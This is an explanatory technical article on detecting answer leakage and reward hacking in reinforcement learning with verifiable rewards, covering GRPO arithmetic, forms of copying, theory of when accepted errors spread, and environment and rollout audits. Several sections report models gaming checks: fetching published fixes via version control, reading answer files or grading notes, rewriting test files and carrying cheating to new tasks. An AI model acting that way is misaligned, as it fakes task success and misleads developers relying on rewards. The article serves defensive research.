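# Detecting answer leakage and copied reference answers in reinforcement-learning responses

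## What counts as a leaked or copied answer

Reinforcement learning scores a system's attempts and trains it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to language models late in training, once the models can write fluent text. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, classifies this late training by its source of feedback. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples to imitate, preference tuning uses a model trained to judge preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check against a stored answer.

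Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has made models better at mathematics and code, but the program that assigns the reward usually checks only the final answer. A model that finds the stored answer in its environment and submits it therefore gets the same reward as a model that solved the problem. An answer is leaked if the model got it from a source the task did not intend it to use. Checking whether an answer is correct does not show where it came from, so detecting leaked answers requires a separate check.

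### The training loop

In one round of training, the policy (the language model being trained) writes several responses to a problem. Each response is called a rollout. For an agent, a model that runs commands and reads their output over many turns, the rollout is the whole session up to the final submission.

A verifier then decides the reward for each rollout. It may be a rule that compares strings, a suite of tests that runs the submitted code, or a judge model, which is a second language model instructed to grade. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge model that receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and replies yes or no. A yes earns a reward of 1 and a no earns 0. The reference answer is whatever the task's author stored as correct, from a bare number to a full worked solution. The policy should not see it during the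 attempt.

Last comes the update. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains that all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a rollout share a single advantage. If one command in a session of two hundred opened the answer file, that command gets the same advantage as the rest.

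### Eight rollouts

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360, and the reference answer is 24. Two of eight rollouts factorise 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiply 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24. Two more copy 24 from text they should not have had access to. The other four give wrong answers.

The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on how many rollouts are rewarded, k out of N. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as √(k/N × (1 − k/N)), which here is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Each rewarded rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, whether it derived the answer or copied it, and each failed rollout has an advantage of −1.

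A different formula would not help. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, but derivations and copies still both get +0.5. The formula uses only the rewards, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that GRPO "does not decide truth by itself".

The other rollouts in the group matter more. If one rollout copies and the other seven fail, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the copy gets an advantage of +2.65. If all eight earn the reward, every advantage is zero, although other terms in the training objective can still update the model (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, 2026). GRPO therefore reinforces copying most strongly on problems the policy cannot otherwise solve, which are also the problems where a developer most wants the success rate to rise.

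*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines an accepted error as a response that the verifier rewards although it fails the intended task. The hacked share is the fraction of rewarded responses that are accepted errors, which is two out of four in the example. RLVR maximises the probability of acceptance regardless of the hacked share, so reward can rise while the hacked share grows. The paper also proves that even a complete training record of prompts, responses and verdicts is not, in general, enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong. A leakage detector therefore needs information that the verifier did not use, such as the text of the hidden solution or a person's label.

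A copied 24 is an error in training because the task is to work the number out, and the two copied rollouts fail to do that even though their final statement is true. It would not matter to someone who only wants the number. Moya and colleagues treat correctness as a property of the prompt and the response alone, so they cannot distinguish two identical responses with different origins. To count leakage as an error, the intended task has to include where the answer came from.

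### Forms of leakage

The forms below overlap, since a reference answer can be in a system prompt or a file. Each invented response answers the divisor problem.

A response copies the reference when it reproduces the stored answer or solution. For example, a policy might answer 18, receive the error message "expected 24, got 18", and then write "Correcting my arithmetic, the number of divisors is 24" without showing any arithmetic. Such leaks are common. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on 147 environments and found that 60 returned some form of the reference to it, most often in feedback text, metadata or exception messages. In software repair, the reference is usually the fix that the project's developers published. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that used the version-control command `git show` to retrieve such a fix for a bug in Django, a web framework.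 *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of Xiaomi models, calls this "solution leakage" and describes a rollout in which the model installed a newer release of the package it had to repair and inspected the source.

Copying does not have to include the final answer. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) separates direct leakage, which states the answer, from answer-equivalent leakage, which states a conclusion that determines it. "The three factors to multiply are 4, 3 and 2" would be answer-equivalent. "Start from the prime factorisation" gives only a useful method, which the paper does not count as leakage. The paper studies self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it writes when given privileged information, such as a worked solution, that it has during training but will not have in use.

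A template response reuses its wording or structure across different problems and earns the reward without addressing them. "Solution: I have checked every step and the result meets all requirements" would fit a question about the divisors of 360 or one about French history. Zhao and colleagues saw this when a training run collapsed. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opener such as "Thought process:", and the judge model kept rewarding them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a wordier version under a rubric, a list of grading criteria, where responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric but left out the requested derivation. Strictly speaking, nothing has leaked in these cases, but they belong with the others because they also earn the reward without a solution, and anyone inspecting rollouts for copying will come across them.

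Repetition alone is weaker evidence of leakage or copying. In a creative-writing experiment from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt had asked for. Such repetition is a good reason to look closer, but a story about a galactic empire may still be what the prompt requested.

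Exposed system-prompt text comes from the standing instructions that the model receives before the problem, which sometimes include notes on grading. For example, a response might say, "The grading notes ask for a factorisation and a final value of 24. The answer is 24." The closest real case is in *IdeaAnchor* (2026), where a model wrote research ideas with a hidden rubric in its context. Without protective measures, every output leaked, as shown by phrases like "the rubric says". The model was producing data for self-distillation, so the case shows that hidden text can leak, but not whether a verifier would reward it.

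Moya and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model to replace a sequence of digits by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that began wrongly but ended with the correct two digits, so a response could pass by copying those two. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. The experimenters had put such hacks in the model's earlier training examples, so GRPO was reinforcing a hack the model had already learned.

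The remaining form is output from the environment (everything an agent can read or run) that the agent presents as its own work. For example, an agent prints a file called expected_output.txt and then writes, "I listed the divisors and counted 24." Only the session log shows that the number came from the file. *AgentSpy* (2026) found two tasks in which an agent ran the stored oracle solution, a script that produces the reference result, instead of computing the result itself.

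Rollouts often mix copying with honest work, so a definition has to cover these cases. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counted a rollout as a hack only if it overwrote the test and also lacked a full correct solution. Even when every rollout that met this definition was removed using perfect labels, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Rollouts that tried to overwrite the test but also solved the task had stayed in training and kept earning reward. By analogy, if a detector doesn't flag copied answers that come with a sound derivation, the model will probably keep looking for the answer.

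In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), "answer leakage" means that a model's reasoning states the final answer before the reasoning ends, which is harmless in an ordinary rollout. A published leakage detector chosen by its name may therefore only find statements like "so the answer is 24".

### What only looks like leakage

A short correct answer may be all the task required. One of the training prompts in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) asks for a direct answer and forbids explanation, so a bare "24" is exactly what it requires. For medical questions, *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) instead treats an answer without detailed reasoning as reward hacking. That is reasonable where the task requires reasoning, but the fault is then the missing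 reasoning, and brevity is not evidence of where the answer came from. The model may also have guessed. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) notes that multiple-choice and true/false questions reward lucky guesses. If the task required reasoning, accepting such a guess is an error, but the answer was not leaked.

Legitimate quotation is harder to identify because it can look identical to copied text. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that were meant to run a simulator and answer from the value it printed. The paper calls an answer "unsupported" when the agent gave it without having seen the correct value. A detector that flags every number found in tool output would flag the agents that did this task as intended. Quotation is legitimate when the task supplied the source for that use, which has to be checked in the task's design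 because the response doesn't show it.

A model may also have memorised an answer before reinforcement learning, from web pages in its pre-training data that contained the problem and its solution. In that case, no text in the session matches what it copied. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect. If a policy would solve a problem without memorisation with probability p₀, and reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, its success rate is (1 − w)p₀ + w. When w is 0.5, the success rate rises from 10% to 55% on a hard problem, but only from 90% to 95% on an easy one. Zarov and colleagues count pre-training memory as a leak channel, which makes sense for judging a benchmark score. It is better treated separately when examining rollouts, because cleaning the environment cannot remove it and comparing the response with text in the session cannot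 detect it.

### The order of work, and two kinds of mistake

Detection starts with identifying the routes by which an answer could reach the policy, because without them there is no source text to compare a response with. The simplest tests on the responses then measure shared text. The copy share is the fraction of a response's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that occur in a hidden source text but not in the problem. *TeachBack* (2026) gives more weight to runs of eight than to runs of four, since long runs seldom match by accident, and warns that paraphrase can evade the measure altogether.

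Developers need to check such a test on responses of known origin before using it to change rewards or discard rollouts. They then handle its findings differently. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) excludes confirmed cases from training and can send suspicious ones to further review. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a second judge examine submissions that passed the tests and gives confirmed hacks zero reward. *MiMo-V2.6* also sets the reward to zero, then recomputes the group's advantages. It reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout its final run, a figure that depends on both the policy's behavior and how many hacks the grader missed.

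The verifier and the detector can both be wrong, and papers tend to call either error a "false positive". Zhao and colleagues use the term for accepted errors by the verifier, in which a judge model rewarded an empty phrase. In *IdeaAnchor* the false positives were false alarms, meaning honest responses that a leakage detector flags. A phrase search flagged two of fifty outputs because they used the word "criterion" in ordinary academic prose. Many accepted errors also involve no leaked answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak and on strengthened code tests and found, in an exploratory analysis, that about half of the extra reward from the weak tests went to wrong code.

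The eight rollouts illustrate the effect of each mistake. Suppose a detector flags two of the four rewarded rollouts, and the developer sets their rewards to zero. The mean is now 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. If both flags were right, the two derivations get +1.73 and the two copies get −0.58, the same as the failures. If the detector caught one copy but wrongly flagged one derivation, that derivation gets −0.58. The missed copy gets +1.73, more than the +1 it would have had with no detector.

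## What the model learns when leaked answers are rewarded

A single update treats a copied 24 and a derived 24 alike. Over hundreds of updates, however, the model can come to mostly copy or mostly derive, and the reward curve can look the same either way. Moya and colleagues worked out when errors that the verifier accepts come to dominate, assuming the verifier doesn't change during training.

### Acceptance and the hacked share

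The analysis uses two quantities. Acceptance, p, is the probability that the verifier rewards a response, averaged over the training prompts. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of rewarded responses that are accepted errors. A response is therefore correct and rewarded with probability p(1 − q), and an accepted error with probability pq. Since rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward is p, regardless of q.

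Suppose a policy starts training with p = 0.25 and q = 0.20. It answers correctly 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% of the time, and another 5% of its responses are accepted errors. Later in training, p is 0.60 and q is 0.75. The average reward has more than doubled, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the run is going well, but correct responses have fallen to 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%.

A growing hacked share does not always mean that the model is getting worse. If p had reached 0.90 with q at 0.50, correct responses would have risen to 45%. Correctness falls only when

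p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers make up a larger share of rewarded responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses overall.

### When accepted errors gain on correct responses

To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues sort responses into three groups: correct, accepted errors and rejected. Each group has a direction in the model's parameters that raises the group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions g for correct responses, h for accepted errors and n for rejected responses. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps, the hacked share grows precisely when

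(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The second term, which the paper calls hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the rewarded responses, so a larger share pushes training harder toward them.

The first term measures a side effect of learning to answer correctly. The difference g − n is the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones, and h − g is the change that favours accepted errors over correct responses. If the two point in the same direction, their product is positive, and training that moves the policy away from rejected responses also moves it toward accepted errors. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and can outweigh hack bias. The paper calls this term "correctness-to-hack leakage", but it has nothing to do with leaked answers, so "spillover" is a safer word here.

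The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group. The model gives each response its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Spillover then equals −1 and hack bias equals 2q, so the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0, or q > 1/2. The log-odds of the accepted error against the correct response change at the rate

(1 − p) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct response)

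With the starting values above, that is 0.75 × (0.05 − 0.20), or about −0.11. Both responses earn reward, so both become more likely. The correct one gains faster because it was more common to begin with, so the shortcut becomes rarer relative to it.

The eight rollouts on the divisors of 360, with two derivations and two copies, are exactly at the tipping point, so a slightly different sample could have moved the update in either direction. The rule also offers no protection on problems the policy cannot solve. If the policy never derives the answer and copies it once in a hundred attempts, p is 0.01 but q is 1, and only the copy earns reward.

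The tipping point of one half applies only to this special case. In a simulation with eight prompts, Moya and colleagues gave each prompt 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected ones, all described by random numerical features. Spillover started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the tipping point was one quarter. All runs began with p at two thirds. When q started at 0.1, correctness rose along with reward. When q started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when q started at 0.5, it fell throughout.

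They then held p at two thirds and q at 0.3, and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness rose throughout when these resembled the accepted errors, but soon fell when they resembled the correct responses, because moving away from the rejected responses also meant moving away from the correct ones. The second case looks more like what happens with copied answers. A failed derivation usually has much in common with a successful one and little in common with a line copied from a file, so penalising failed derivations may push the policy away from deriving. The simulation involved no text, so this is only a plausible extension of the result.

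Their language-model experiment, the digit-replacement task with a misleading hint, started from demonstrations that were half correct responses and half hacks. Because the two kinds of response were about equally common at the start, the experiment doesn't show how a rare shortcut could take over.

### Shortcuts that work on many problems

A rare shortcut can become dominant if it earns reward on many different problems. Each correct answer is specific to its problem, but a model that learns to read the grading notes can use them wherever they appear. All problems train the same weights, so each rewarded use of the notes makes the model more likely to use them on other problems.

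In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this by training a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 multiplications from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The model always answered with one of the 100 two-digit strings, so they could compute the probability of every answer instead of sampling. The verifier accepted the right product and, for each problem, one wrong string. The setups ranged from a different wrong string for each problem to the same one for all 64, with the same rate of verifier error at both extremes.

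Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the right answer with probability 0.44, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of the total probability it gave to answers the verifier accepted. When the verifier accepted a different wrong string for each problem, training cut that share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong string for every problem, the share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 84.0%.

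Individual runs varied widely around the average. Across ten runs with the universal string, the final share ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median slightly below the starting value. Whether the share rose or fell also depended on the size of the training steps. With steps three times as large, the share of the universal error increased in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while an error accepted on only one problem still declined. Under GRPO with groups of eight sampled responses, the share fell by 10 points for single-problem errors and rose by 66 points for universal ones. The change switched from a fall to a rise when about 27% of the problems accepted the same string.

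To check that shared weights were responsible, the experimenters gave each problem its own copy of the network, all starting from the same checkpoint. The number of problems that accepted the error then no longer mattered. Even the universal string's share fell by 9 points, and accuracy reached 95.9%. With separate parameters, the formula from the simple case above also applies again to two accepted responses to one problem. The more probable response gains, at a rate that shrinks as the pass rate rises.

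Sharing works in both directions because the advantage compares each response with the average for its own problem. Suppose the string 97 earns reward on some problems and fails on others. Wherever the verifier accepts it, the update makes 97 more likely, and wherever the verifier rejects it, the update makes 97 less likely. Both updates alter the same weights, so each affects every problem. In an idealised model, the net push is upward when

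share of the model's 97s that fall on accepting problems > current pass rate

The share on the left must also be weighted by how strongly training on one problem affects another. Since the pass rate normally rises during training, an error can become more common at first and less common later. An error accepted everywhere has a share of 1 and stays above the threshold. Li and colleagues warn that the inequality describes only one part of the update and that other parts are about as large, so it indicates a direction but cannot predict where a run will end.

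The effect of leaky problems depends on where the model already makes the mistake, as well as on how many of them there are. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught the model to produce each wrong string mostly on the problems that accept it, so an error accepted on a quarter of the problems had 68% of its probability there. When the same string was spread evenly over all problems, rejections sharply reduced its probability unless every problem accepted it.

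Li and colleagues tested two repairs to a verifier that accepted one universal wrong string and one problem-specific wrong string on each problem. One repair removed the universal string, and the other removed all the specific ones. Both eliminated the same number of accepted errors, but removing the universal string left accuracy 8 points higher than removing the specific ones with the smaller training steps, and 38 points higher with the larger steps. Neither the error count nor the verifier's own reward, which stayed at 0.973 or above in every case, would have revealed this difference.

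The setting is far from a real training run. The model had two layers, the experimenters planted the errors through supervised training, and a shared error always meant one identical string. Copied answers are seldom identical. A model may copy 24 on one problem and 18 on the next, so the responses share only the habit of looking for the answer. The theory should still apply, since it depends on whether the same internal machinery produces the responses, not on whether the strings match, but nobody has measured that for copying. A judge model that rewards the same empty opener on any question, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, is closer to the case of one identical string.

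### What the training record cannot show

The verifier's outputs, including the reward, are not enough to detect these shifts. To prove this, Moya and colleagues compare two imaginary training runs with the same prompts, verifier, starting model and random numbers. In the first run every accepted response is correct, and in the second some are errors. The training procedure never uses the correctness labels, so both runs sample the same responses, assign the same rewards, make the same updates and produce identical logs. An alarm computed from the log therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are errors.

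Knowing that some responses are wrong does not help a monitor find them. If a labelling contains both correct responses and errors, swapping the two labels on every accepted response leaves the log unchanged. The monitor therefore gives each accepted response the same verdict under both labellings, and that verdict must be wrong under one of them. So for any monitor and any accepted response, there is a labelling under which the monitor errs on that response at least half the time.

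This covers most of what a training dashboard displays, including reward, gradient norms and the distance between the current policy and the starting one. Many developers penalise that distance, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, to keep the policy from drifting. The penalty limits hacking in one sense. If the average divergence from a reference policy is K, the probability of accepted errors can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(K/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 0.10. The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction, and if the starting model already copies often, staying close to it preserves the copying.

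The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every labelling consistent with the verifier, so it does not rule out detection in general. Knowledge of the task can exclude many of those labellings. For example, a person who knows that a problem requires a derivation can reject a response without one. Moya and colleagues use correctness labels on a sample of accepted responses to steer training away from errors.

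The analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response, that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that updates follow the exact gradient. A real run only approximates these conditions, and its updates use noisy samples and finite steps. The condition for growth also applies only to a single moment, so a hacked share that is growing now may later stop growing.

When answers leak, the most doubtful assumption in the mathematics is that correctness depends only on the prompt and the response and stays fixed. Early in training, a policy might factorise 360 and arrive at 24. Later, it might take 24 from its system prompt and write the same factorisation underneath. If the task forbids copying, the same text was correct early in training and is now an error, which violates the assumption. Treating the whole agent session as the response solves part of the problem,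 because a session that opens the answer file differs from one that does not. It does not help when the answer is already in the model's context, because reading it there leaves no trace.

### Inherited errors and amplified ones

Experiments on language models have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning makes accepted errors more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang found almost no sign that it does. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, in two versions that differed only in the tests that decided the reward. One version used the roughly three tests that come with each task, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps each time, and chose the main comparisons in advance.

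Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and defined a task's leakiness as the fraction of programs passing the weak tests that failed the stronger ones. Leakiness predicted well on which tasks incorrect programs would later be rewarded. Over 216 tasks, its rank correlation with the hacked share during training was 0.80. Controlling for difficulty barely changed the correlation (0.79), and in two other model families it was 0.81 and 0.70. On tasks that the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

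The overall hacked share barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, and it did not grow when training was continued to twice the length. The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on unseen tasks the two versions ended 0.20 points apart, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang also checked the untrained models for the typical wrong outputs of 11 persistently leaky tasks. For nine of the 11, those outputs were at least as common in the untrained models' samples, after filtering with the same weak tests, as they were after training.

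Zhang concludes that the weak tests fail to correct wrong programs the model already writes, rather than teaching it to write them. The comparison with untrained models is exploratory, and the results cover small models and short runs. The wrong programs were also honest attempts that happened to pass, with no signs of an attempt to cheat, so they provide limited evidence about copying.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found strong growth. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that everything passes, or change the target to a number it can reach. The experimenters could always check the original puzzle, so they knew exactly when a rewarded response was an accepted error.

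Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was applied to them directly. The experimenters then prepared the other models with about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, a stronger model that had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. They had kept every example that passed the tests, as is common practice, so about 1.2% of the final set, fewer than 200 examples, contained cheating.

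After this preparation, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning changed that within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of responses at their peak during training, and in over 96% in the final evaluation. Cheating stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B, however, and below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

Part of this resistance came from the low concentration of cheating in the examples. In a second test, every training set had 2,000 examples, and 5%, 10% or 20% of them contained cheating. Llama-3.2-3B then reached about 80% in all three conditions, even though the 5% set had only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the first set. The examples also influenced which trick a model adopted. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone,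 always changed the target.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating, and also found that a policy trained only on the test result quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, kept cheating low and brought accuracy close to that of a policy trained on the true result.

Other studies suggest that verifier errors do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped the verifier's verdicts, with new flips in each pass over the data. According to Li and colleagues, up to 20% noise lowered validation reward by at most one point, while *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* puts the tolerable level at 15%. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in theory, finding that noise affects the speed of training but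 not its final result, as long as the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones.

Random errors average out because a wrong answer that earns reward once probably won't earn it the next time, whereas a leaked answer earns reward every time. Leaked answers are therefore more like systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026) tested such errors by planting them in an arithmetic verifier. Training slowed, stalled or collapsed depending on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. Evidence that models tolerate random noise is thus no reason to leave an answer file where the model can read it.

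This does not explain why the leaky tests and Countdown-Code gave different results, since the errors in both are systematic. Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how many problems share the error. A wrong program that passes three weak tests earns reward on only one task, while rewriting the test file works on every puzzle. Based on their results, we would then expect little growth in the first case and strong growth in the second, which is what the two experiments found. The fit is imperfect, because errors confined to one problem shrank in the multiplication experiment but stayed level in the coding experiment.

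They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how widely the model's accepted errors are shared across problems in either experiment. A direct test would use one language model and the same number of planted cheating examples in every run, varying only the fraction of problems on which the trick works. If sharing is the cause, the trick should fade when it works on few problems and spread when it works on most. The effect of model choice would need to be studied separately, since Llama-3.1-8B did not adopt a trick that worked on every problem, while Qwen3-8B did.

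Training settings could also account for some of the disagreement. If the objective includes a KL penalty and training reaches the exact optimum, the policy keeps the starting model's odds between any two responses with equal reward. Accepted errors then keep the same share on every problem, which is pure inheritance. Practical runs stop well short of that optimum and often use no penalty, as in Zhang's experiment. A strong penalty also has drawbacks, since in the multiplication experiment it cancelled the harmless decline of single-problem errors and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

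Finally, the hacked share pooled across problems can rise even when the share on each problem stays the same. For example, an easy problem might have 90% acceptance and no errors, while a hard one has 10% acceptance and every accepted response is an error. Errors then make up 10% of all accepted responses. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both problems, errors make up 50%, although the share on each problem hasn't changed. Li and colleagues therefore average the share over problems. A developer who tracks only the pooled share, which is the q of the earlier analysis, could mistake higher acceptance on leaky problems for a new tendency to cheat.

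The hypothesis implies that, for copied answers, the number of tasks on which the same kind of leak works matters more than the total number of leaks. A fix left in one repository's history helps on only one task, but if many repositories contain their fixes, searching the history becomes a general skill that training strengthens each time it earns reward. The leaks that Zarov and colleagues found came through different channels, so no single trick would have worked in all of those environments.

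### Spread to other tasks and wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to exploit leaked answers in one environment can keep cheating in others. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, an ordinary set of programming problems, with some tests visible and others hidden. They used a judge model to look for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Cheating learned on the arithmetic puzzles carried over to these problems, even though the models had not been trained to cheat on them. Copying expected values into a program is similar to copying a reference answer, so removing a leak from one environment may not remove the behavior the model learned there.

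*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models which learned to hack rewards in a developer's real training environments also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the hacks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that this effect appears to depend on the behavior counting as cheating, and a program with an unnoticed bug does not count. By that reasoning, an agent that searches for the answer file is a greater concern than a model that passes a weak test by accident, even if both add equally to the hacked share.

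## Finding the routes by which answers reach the model

A policy can learn to fetch answers only if it can reach them. Finding the routes means checking everything the policy can see or run, and then what it did, because the policy finds routes that developers overlook. Zarov and colleagues did both when they trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter multi-agent model. They audited their environments before training, but first found many kinds of fault in the rollouts rather than in code review. Over the run, they merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories, for broken tasks and crashes as well as leaks.

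### Scans before training

Leaks are easiest to find in the text that every rollout starts from. In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,686 environments in which an agent tests a hypothesis on a scientific dataset. They listed what the agent may see (the hypothesis, the data files and the output of its own code) and what only the verifier may use (the reference values, the tolerances for accepting an answer and a hidden graph of the analysis steps). Any scan for leaks needs such a list to define what counts as exposed.

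They then searched all 1,686 prompts for reference values, tolerances, names of hidden steps, traces of the checking code and markers that only the task generator should use. They also searched 5,620 example transcripts for the same items, except reference values. These transcripts were the demonstrations for supervised training before reinforcement learning, so a leak in them could have taught the model to rely on hidden material.

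Searching the transcripts for reference values would flag successful work, because an honest analysis also computes the value and prints it. Xu and colleagues address this in the verifier, which derives the relevant quantities from the evidence the code produced and gives no credit for a printed number alone.

Neither scan flagged anything. But Xu and colleagues exclude any prompt or transcript that fails, so these results cover only the cleaned set and don't show how common leaks were before cleaning. They also compared the hashes (digital fingerprints) of 2,461 training data files with those of three benchmarks and found no match. That rules out exact copies, but not the same data saved in another form.

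Searching for exact strings also misses a solution described in other words. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark in which coding agents change real software projects. A language model compared each instruction with the hidden tests and the reference patch, which is the code change the project's developers made. Some instructions walked through the patch file by file, and others copied expected values from the tests. Engineers repaired 18 leaky tasks, and another four were dropped. They also rejected 26 claims of leakage. Leakage was the type of flag that most often turned out to be wrong, so a person should check such claims before anyone rewrites a task. The engineers' rule was that an instruction must state every behaviour the tests check, but not how the reference patch implements it.

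Notes written for people can also leak answers. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) compared formats for the responses that software returns to an agent. In an early version of the experiment, a verbose format did about as well as the proposed one because the verbose messages already contained the answer. A field meant to remind the experimenter what counted as success also revealed the answer, by stating that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. The paper recommends auditing both the task text and the responses the agent gets back.

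### Auditing the rollouts

Zarov and colleagues ran an audit round every one to three days. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across the 147 environments. For each session, they extracted a record of every tool result (its text, reward and metadata), every error and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check on these records.

Run-wide invariants are conditions that every session should meet, whatever its task. The audit looked for sessions with more than one final result, results that the environment accepted after the final one, and rewards that were not finite numbers. These faults can let a policy exploit a leak, even though they are not leaks themselves. For example, a policy that sees the message "expected 24, got 18" can earn full reward by submitting 24, but only if it is allowed to submit again. Forty-eight environments received a fix that stops repeat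 submissions from being graded again.

Health rates measure the share of sessions that end in an exception or an infrastructure failure. If the environment scores a crash as zero, training treats it as a real failure. Zarov and colleagues note that these false zeros correlate with behaviour, so they bias learning. For example, if long derivations time out more often than quick look-ups, the zeros favour look-ups. When the error rate is high, the error messages are also worth reading because they may contain the reference answer.

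Signatures are patterns in the agent's commands and the output they produce. The audit searched for reads of the grader's files, version-control commands that reach beyond the task's starting point, downloads from code-hosting sites, text in feedback that resembles a reference answer, and scripts that go through the environment's test files. A signature can be as simple as a phrase. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) counts phrases such as "git log --all" in the rollouts to track attempts to read a project's history.

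A match shows only that the agent tried a route, which may not have worked. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed a coding model's rollouts in environments that had already been partly cleaned. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all rollouts. It searched the repository's history in 21.1% of rollouts and passed in 56.6% of those. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of rollouts and passed in 72.3% of those.

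Comparing pass rates in this way helps an auditor decide which matches to read first. It cannot show that a route is closed, because an agent may look for the fix mainly when a task is hard, and a working route could then have a below-average pass rate.

The last check starts from the scores. When many sessions end on exactly the same score, a constant answer is usually earning part of the reward. Zarov and colleagues also rebuilt the submitted work from the log of edits for the three best sessions in each environment and examined what it did. Because the auditor works backwards from the reward, this can expose a route nobody has thought of, such as a program that only looks up stored outputs. It is less useful when rewards are only 0 or 1, since hundreds of sessions may tie for first place and three are a small sample.

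Zarov and colleagues confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

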